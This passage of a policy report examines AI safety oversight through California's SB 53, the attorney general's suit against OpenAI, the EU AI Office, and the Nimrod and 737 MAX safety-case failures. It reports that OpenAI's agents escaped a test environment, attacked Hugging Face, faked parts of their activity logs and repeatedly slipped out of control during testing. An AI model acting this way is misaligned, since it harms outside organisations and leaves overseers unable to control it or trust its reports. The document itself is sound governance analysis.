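Publication let the Midas Project spot a possible violation within days using only the framework and the safety report, without help from the state or anyone inside OpenAI. But it could compare only what OpenAI had written, and had no access to the company's evidence on autonomy.

#### The incident that nobody had to report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack in July "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

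SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone is hurt or killed. A third requires catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face did not come close to any of these.

The last kind, which is harder to dismiss, covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as plainly within that exception. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs without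 being asked. The exception arguably covers the hacking but not the deception. It is also debatable whether the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. In practice the company decides first, because the state cannot review a report it has not received.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused only on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though he told KQED he still thinks SB 53 is strong.

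#### Confidential summaries

The quarterly summaries could be the state's best source on models the public has never seen, but each one is a company's summary of its own assessment. SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services to review the summaries, and it does not expressly allow the office to demand the full assessment or object to its conclusions. If a company never assessed the risk of a particular test environment, its summary will not cover that risk.

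The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, with good reason, since they may describe weaknesses an attacker could use. But the exemption also means outsiders cannot do for internal models what the Midas Project did for GPT-5.3-Codex.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees are the only source of information under SB 53 that does not depend on management's account. The law bars a developer from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

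Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. This is probably the law's most useful provision for a board. In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors relied on privately shared screenshots. Directors are now legally entitled to hear the warnings that safety staff send through the channel, although the law doesn't say what directors must do about them.

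The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. The bill lost its protection for contractors as it went through the legislature. The list of people an employee may safely tell does not include outside evaluators such as METR, which matters given that in October OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had been its technical contact with METR.

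### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta has learned more by investigating than he would have through SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, and Bonta sued on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its monitoring and answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out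 over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes. But Bonta put the older laws first, and they suit the case better in that they do not require a death or a billion dollars in damage.

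Bonta named the OpenAI Foundation, the Safety and Security Committee's parent nonprofit, as a defendant alongside the corporation, so the suit could be the first to impose legal consequences on an organisation for failing to oversee a safety framework. The suit does not name any individual director as a defendant.

### Do enforceable promises get smaller?

A company that can be penalised for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Its lawyers will want to replace "will" with "may" and leave out any commitment a future executive might regret. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. If so, the law could gradually turn frameworks into descriptions of what companies would have done anyway.

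OpenAI's two frameworks offer some support for this. The one that counts under California law is broader than the Preparedness Framework, partly because the law requires it to be. But it omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development of a Critical model, which would burden OpenAI more than any other commitment.

The wider trend is harder to attribute to SB 53. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED. OpenAI and Anthropic had each loosened a commitment in the spring of 2025, months before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic dropped its promise on absolute risk soon after the penalties began, but it cited competition as the reason. A $1 million fine is also a weak motive compared with the cost of pausing a large training run.

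The usual reply is that a modest promise the state can enforce is worth more than a grand one that nobody can. This is convincing for promises that a company would have dropped as soon as they became expensive, but less so for promises it would mostly have kept out of pride or fear of embarrassment, because the public is worse off without those. The reply also depends on someone enforcing the modest promise, and SB 53 does not appear to have led to any public penalties in its first eleven months.

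Companies now have a reason to look less hard for their own lapses, a drawback that neither side emphasizes. In 2024 Anthropic could publish a list of its lapses and suffer only some bad press, but today the same list could be evidence of several violations.

A legal minimum would address the problem more directly, since a company cannot weaken a duty it did not write. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to add similar requirements to the law, covering monitoring of models during training and testing and stronger cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the costs could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he acknowledged that the protections might also be necessary.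 His objection is weaker while the framework rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard set by the law rather than by the developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

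New York will also require companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the large developers, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. New York won't approve frameworks either, but a specialist office at a financial regulator may be better able to ask difficult questions than California's emergency services agency.

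As of mid-November 2026, no federal law overrode either act. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress. In October, companies were starting to adopt a safety framework from President Trump. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes that framework as self-regulatory, and a voluntary scheme cannot displace a state statute. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

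## The European Union: a framework is sent to a regulator that can question it

A company that signs the European Union's code for advanced AI must send its complete safety framework to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. California gets only the published version and some confidential summaries. The AI Office can demand explanations and fine a company that does not answer. But it does not approve frameworks, and a company can adopt one without waiting for a response.

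The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as examples. A company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks.

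The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in detail how to do this. Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company can use other means to show that it complies with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

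Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among them. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* mentions "notable exceptions" without naming any. The best known is Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers frameworks. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has not promised to send the Office a framework by a set date, so the Office may have to ask for one.

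### What the framework must contain

The framework must describe the company's risk tiers (its capability thresholds) and the safeguards each tier would require. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also explain when it will run quick extra tests during development, who is responsible for managing risk, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead.

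One useful requirement is that the company estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, and give its assumptions. In April 2025 OpenAI had no safeguards for a model with Critical cyber capabilities because it had no such model. An estimated date for such a model would have given a reader an obvious reason to ask when OpenAI planned to write the safeguards.

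The company promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This promise covers more than release, and it resembles the commitment on absolute risk that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026. The company decides what counts as acceptable, but the Office has some basis for objecting to lax criteria, because the company must justify them, include a safety margin and keep the framework "state-of-the-art". California's SB 53 sets no comparable standard.

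The Code also leaves approval to the company. A framework is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require, so the chief executive can approve it alone if those procedures allow it. The company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the Office access within five business days of confirming it. The Office could therefore have as little as a week to read a new framework before the release.

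| Document | When the AI Office receives it | When the company must update or review it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of confirmation, unredacted | Review at least every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may be inadequate or the company may not be following it |
| Model Report | By the time of release, with only the redactions that national security law requires | When the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined, and usually every six months for the company's most capable models |
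| Serious incident report | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, with a final report within 60 days after that |
| Records of key decisions | On request | No fixed interval |

The yearly review must list any times the company did not follow its framework and explain why. When the company changes the framework, it must include a changelog that gives its reasons.

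The public may see much less of a company's framework than the Office does. A company has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive material. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one of these summaries for EU purposes. The Office should have a fuller document, which may not have some of the gaps critics have found in the public one.

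### What a Model Report adds

A framework describes how a company will make decisions, and a Model Report explains a particular decision. The report must give a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, describe how the company decided to go ahead, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The list is especially helpful because a regulator can later ask whether any of those conditions has occurred.

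The company must also supply all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it drew out the model's abilities. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and provide more if the Office asks. A specialist could use these samples to check whether a low score meant the model lacked an ability or the test was badly designed. If no independent outside evaluator took part, the company must explain why it didn't need one.

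The report can still arrive too late to affect the release. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, and a company acting in good faith can delay it by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the full test results, so the Office might have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for up to three weeks.

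#### When a report goes out of date

Companies must update a Model Report if the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially. Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet. Serious incidents and near misses can also require an update.

OpenAI's public summary is slightly looser than the Code about the six-monthly update. The Code excuses a company from the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's summary requires only that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and does not mention the other two. Read literally, this wording would let OpenAI skip the update for a model that had gained access to new tools but was no more capable, although its general rule on updates might still cover the change.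 The wording could be defended as a simplification, but leaving out affordances was unfortunate because agents had caused trouble over the summer by getting out of a test environment.

#### Incidents

Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody is hurt. The five days begin when the company learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The attack on Hugging Face, which California's emergency office said did not meet its reporting threshold, looks like the kind of event this rule was meant for. But OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, so the rule would not have required it to notify the Office while the attack was happening.

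An article linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notification followed the post.

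### What the company's own board must do

The Code divides responsibility for risk into four jobs. Someone must oversee the company's risk management, someone must own the risks, someone must support and monitor the work, and someone must provide assurance that it is adequate. A company is presumed to have divided these jobs properly if it follows a model arrangement:

- A board committee or a suitable independent body oversees the whole process.
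- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive, who does not run research or products, monitors the risks.
- An internal audit chief or similar person checks the process and reports to the board or independent body.

This arrangement would give directors two sources of information besides the executives who want to release the model. The company's management bodies must also make sure the people in these jobs have enough money, staff, computing power and access to information. However, the chapter does not require the board to approve the framework. Its section on responsibilities mentions board approval only in an example, in which a smaller company's board might assess risk management by approving the yearly review.

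Companies may have found these rules hard to apply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting them, focuses on the four jobs because, in its assessment, they most need clarification. It came out in late October, almost three months after enforcement began, and includes a detailed checklist for companies.

#### OpenAI Ireland's board

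OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary of OpenAI, is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. OpenAI gives the subsidiary's board "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes.

The summary does not name these directors. If they are executives of the parent company, they may know a lot about the models, but they would be overseeing colleagues or even themselves. Outside directors would be more independent but would depend more on what the parent sent them. The summary also does not identify who holds the monitoring and assurance jobs, though the version sent to the Office should.

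The Irish directors oversee decisions that the parent's management makes on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The published documents do not make management or the advisory group answerable to the Irish board. Like the parent's Safety and Security Committee, the board gets to see material updates to the framework, but the summary does not mention any right to see test results or the advisory group's recommendations.

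The directors could insist on reading each Model Report before release and ask which of its assumptions the staff were least sure about. They have a good argument for demanding both, because their company is legally responsible for the report and the Code requires the people in charge of oversight to have access to information. With both, they would know much more about the model than OpenAI's directors knew about GPT-4 in 2022.

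They would find it harder to learn about events that never appeared in a report. An Irish director could have found out about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack only if someone at the parent recognised them as near misses and passed them on. There is no public evidence of whether anyone did.

Even a well-informed Irish board would have limited power. It could presumably refuse to offer a model in the EU, which would be expensive for OpenAI, but it could not stop its parent company from training the model, testing it or releasing it in the United States.

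### The AI Office's powers

Companies' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, far above California's.

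The Office can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare. Refusing to answer is also punishable on its own, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company therefore has a strong reason to answer accurately even if its framework is lawful. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

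Enforcement against model providers reportedly began on schedule, although the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### About 40 people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and Fortune (2026) reports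 that the EU is expanding it.

The Commission does not appear to have published how many frameworks and Model Reports it has received. METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks gives a rough idea of the scale, though not all of them have signed the Code. Forty people can read a dozen frameworks, but they would have more trouble keeping up with amendments as frequent as Anthropic's, and with the Model Reports if these are as long as Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

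Checking the claims in those reports would take much more work than reading them. To repeat a company's test, the Office would need about the same access, computing power and skill as the company's own testers. Forty specialists could do this for only a few important claims a year, so they would have to choose carefully which ones to check.

### What the Office has done so far

Since 2025 the Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. The European Commission describes these as its first tool of choice, even now that it can issue fines. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, calls the supervision before August very cooperative. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by 31 July the Commission was in talks with the two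 companies about their models' attacks on other organisations.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored models after release. She did not say which companies had received the requests.

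*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged these insufficient. This is the clearest public sign that the Office reads what companies send and notices what is missing. In November the Commission asked the two companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, how their safety practices had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

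#### Does the Act cover testing?

The two companies may be able to argue that the incidents fall outside the Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release. A New York Times article, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), calls the Hugging Face attack a murky area for enforcement. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

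The exemption looks weaker for one of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already OpenAI's flagship. The Office could say it was asking about the risks of a model on the market, and the test had revealed them. It has a less obvious answer for the other model, which was unreleased. If the exemption holds, the Office could have a complete framework describing how a company tests its models and still be unable to penalise the company for a dangerous test.

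#### The frameworks themselves

The Office does not seem to have published an assessment of any company's framework. It has announced no fines under these rules, and there is no public record of it ordering a company to change a threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Office has compared the frameworks or considers any of them inadequate. Private questions from the Office could also have led a company to improve its framework, and the public would see only a new version number.

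Confidentiality is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, and a company may admit weaknesses in private that it would hide in public. But outsiders then have to trust that the Office is diligent, much as the Office has to trust some of what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, several civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs to be able to verify them.

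Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office enforces the rules using definitions that companies largely control, and cannot see judgments such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make companies disclose them without dictating what they should be. Her criticism is slightly too strong for companies that have signed the Code, because they must keep records of key decisions for the Office and explain how they decided to go ahead. But the Office has to request those records, and a company may not have thought a decision to stop testing was important enough to write down.

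Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Such a team could notice a strange test result before anyone had decided whether to report it. For now, the Office chooses which companies to question based partly on private conversations. Virkkunen said some companies received no request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The public has no way to check whether those companies answered everything well.

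## The Nimrod safety case: three organisations signed and none checked

No official inquiry has yet obtained the records behind an AI company's safety framework, so it is hard to tell how closely the people who approve one have read it. But after a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, an inquiry obtained the records behind its safety case, a structured argument that it was safe to use. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, spent two years investigating how three organisations had produced and accepted the safety case, and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases too, and OpenAI has guidelines for them.

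### The fire

Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand Province on 2 September 2006 when it took on fuel from a tanker aircraft. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another part of the aircraft. They sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, said that the crew never had a chance of controlling the fire, because it was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

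Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a compartment containing a very hot air duct. The danger had built up in stages as the manufacturers fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

### How the safety case got its signatures

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, so that engineers would find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, so it was looking for dangers its predecessors had designed in. The customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, had to accept BAE's work and then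 complete the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" in the work it handed over. The two groups overlapped, and both included Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot-air duct. BAE had therefore listed the hazard that would destroy XV230 but had not properly assessed it.

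At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that its work was complete and ready to sign off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. For many of them, it had only vaguely recommended "further work". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

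The misleading presentation only partly excuses the people who watched it, because the Nimrod team could have found the open hazards by reading the reports it was accepting. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, by contrast, the regulator lacked key facts.

QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. It had sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It had also never clarified its role, which may explain some of the other failings, since an adviser who is unsure whether he is supposed to audit the work can easily end up just attending the meeting.

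The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without adequate supervision. It did not read BAE's reports carefully or follow its own safety management plan, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ's presence at the meetings may have made that last omission harder to notice.

After signing, the team still had to rate the hazards that BAE had left unfinished. This gave it a second chance to catch H73, but it rated the hazard "Tolerable". The team made this mistake itself, although Haddon-Cave wrote that it had "outsourced its thinking".

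There was also a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that nobody considered what the incident meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. Its author is a safety specialist who discussed the review with Haddon-Cave while it was under way.

### What a careful reader could have found

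The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* goes through some of the errors.

| Subject | What was in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-air ducts | Insulation kept their surfaces cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | About 30 a year in 1988, and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
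| Fuel escaping during refuelling | No mention of the danger from a valve just in front of the compartment | Fuel had already been known to escape from the valve, run back along the fuselage and get inside again |

A mechanic could have found the missing insulation, which a manager could not have discovered from a desk. Anyone could have checked the leak rate by asking the people who repaired the leaks. But the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The full version was accessible from a single computer terminal at a BAE site.

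A reader with no knowledge of aviation could have noticed that 40% of the hazards were open. That reader might not have guessed that H73 was the one to worry about, but would have had good reason not to sign.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise to document that the aircraft was safe. He compared the work to archaeology, because staff dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft met its requirements when they should have been looking for ways it could catch fire.

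The assumption was weaker than it sounded, because much of the record came from years when the Nimrod was equipped and used differently. For roughly the first 20 of those 30 years, it did not have its permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF began to use the fleet much more heavily only in the late 1990s.

The ministry's team was also under a lot of pressure. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, describes years of reorganisation after 1998 and a target to cut the defence logistics organisation's output costs by 20% in five years. A team that reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness in 1998 warned about falling staff numbers and declining experience, and officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". George Baber, who led the project team, told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of senior oversight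 above him. Haddon-Cave thought that these pressures partly explained the personal failures of Baber and a colleague, but did not excuse them.

The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose food-safety plan contained physically impossible claims about how fast his meat cooled. Inspectors missed them, and an outbreak of illness followed.

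### From safety cases to "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases". People whose task is to show that an aircraft is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, and he hoped the new name would direct their attention to what could go wrong. He recommended a single, concise risk case for each type of aircraft, owned by the regulator and kept for as long as the aircraft lasted. The regulator and the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. It would have to provide only "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

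He also criticised audits that checked whether staff had followed the process but not whether the safety case was any good. He endorsed the work of Tim Kelly, of the University of York, who argued that a safety case needs people who can challenge it, whom organisations often forget, as well as people who can write it.

The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, one important result was the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. But the authority's manual still uses "safety case" instead of the new name. It defines a safety case as a compelling argument that an aircraft "is safe", which is very close to the definition Haddon-Cave wanted to replace. The manual concedes that these documents are all too often just a store of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the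 argument. The ministry created a regulator fairly quickly but has had more trouble changing how people write and read safety cases.

### What the organisations said in reply

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems admitted "a number of failings" in how it had applied its internal procedures and apologised unreservedly for them. This was narrower than the review's finding that BAE had deliberately withheld the number of unfinished hazards. An archived news report, News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that BAE had been "a company in denial" throughout his review.

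BAE also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE had a point, since investigators had to cut short their work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. However, the British and American accident investigation agencies confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's own inquiry, on which Haddon-Cave relied. The criticism of the approval process also does not depend on exactly where the fuel came from, because QinetiQ had signed reports without reading them.

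QinetiQ said that it wanted time to digest the review before responding in detail, and that it would try to learn from it.

Baber had told the inquest in 2008 that his team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if it had known then what it knew later, according to a BBC report that a user reposted in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Hindsight is a weak defence because H73 was already on the team's list.

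### What carries over to AI frameworks

An AI company's directors could ask the questions that the Nimrod team did not. They could ask for a list of every risk that staff have not resolved or rated, with the name of whoever is responsible for each. They could tell if the list was too long without understanding how the company trained a model.

Directors should also find out what an outside reviewer has read. METR, for example, explained publicly how limited its work on Anthropic's August Risk Report was. If Anthropic's board took the yearly review of the company's compliance as evidence that the company's conclusions were right, it would make the mistake Haddon-Cave criticised in military audits.

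Management's briefings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could leave out as much as BAE's presentation did. It is encouraging that the committee has asked for more data, because neither QinetiQ nor the ministry seems to have done so in 2004. The nearest equivalent to the mechanics at Kinloss is probably the staff who test a model and work with it every day. Anthropic sends its board staff criticisms of each Risk Report, and a similar practice might have alerted the ministry to the fuel leaks.

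Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases in-house applies less well to AI companies. He gave it because the armed services knew the aircraft and their own people flew in it. AI companies already write their frameworks in-house, but they profit from a release while much of the danger falls on outsiders. The part of his recommendation more relevant to them is that the regulator should own the document.

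The other big difference is that a new AI model lacks the Nimrod's decades of service history. Nobody can claim that a model is safe because it has run for 30 years, which removes one source of complacency. But before a model's release, a director also has nothing like the Nimrod's repair records, which contradicted its safety case. The closest substitute is experience with earlier models, which Anthropic already cites in its Risk Report. This is reasonable evidence, but it could lead people to assume again that the system is "safe anyway", especially if the new model has more access and more tools.

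AI developers also understand their models much less well than engineers understand fuel and hot metal. Haddon-Cave could conclude with some confidence that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. A board could read every page of an AI safety case, question every open item and still approve a dangerous model, because the tests may have missed the danger.

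## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator and a board that lacked the key facts

The organisations that accepted the Nimrod safety case could have found its gaps by reading it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was in a harder position when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, because some of the documents it relied on described an earlier version of MCAS, a critical piece of flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing's directors knew even less about the software than the FAA did.

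Two inquiries examined the certification records. The FAA commissioned the first, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), from specialists at the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the second, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which is much harsher and accuses the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". The two reports agree on most of the facts about MCAS.

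### How MCAS grew

The MAX was an update of the 737 with larger engines that used less fuel. The size and position of these engines tended to make the nose rise too far in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The software pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilot.

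Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare situation at high speed. The software would activate only if both the G-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly at low speed close to a stall, and on 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a bigger role for MCAS. The new version could activate at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old limit. A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to activate it.

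If the sensor's reading stayed wrong, MCAS could activate repeatedly. It did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of Boeing's fixes to the system.

The redesign also made it much more important for pilots to react quickly. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would have moved a little over one degree by then, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. A full 2.5-degree movement took just over nine seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing repeatedly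 cited this test in internal records but never told the FAA about it, and no rule required it to.

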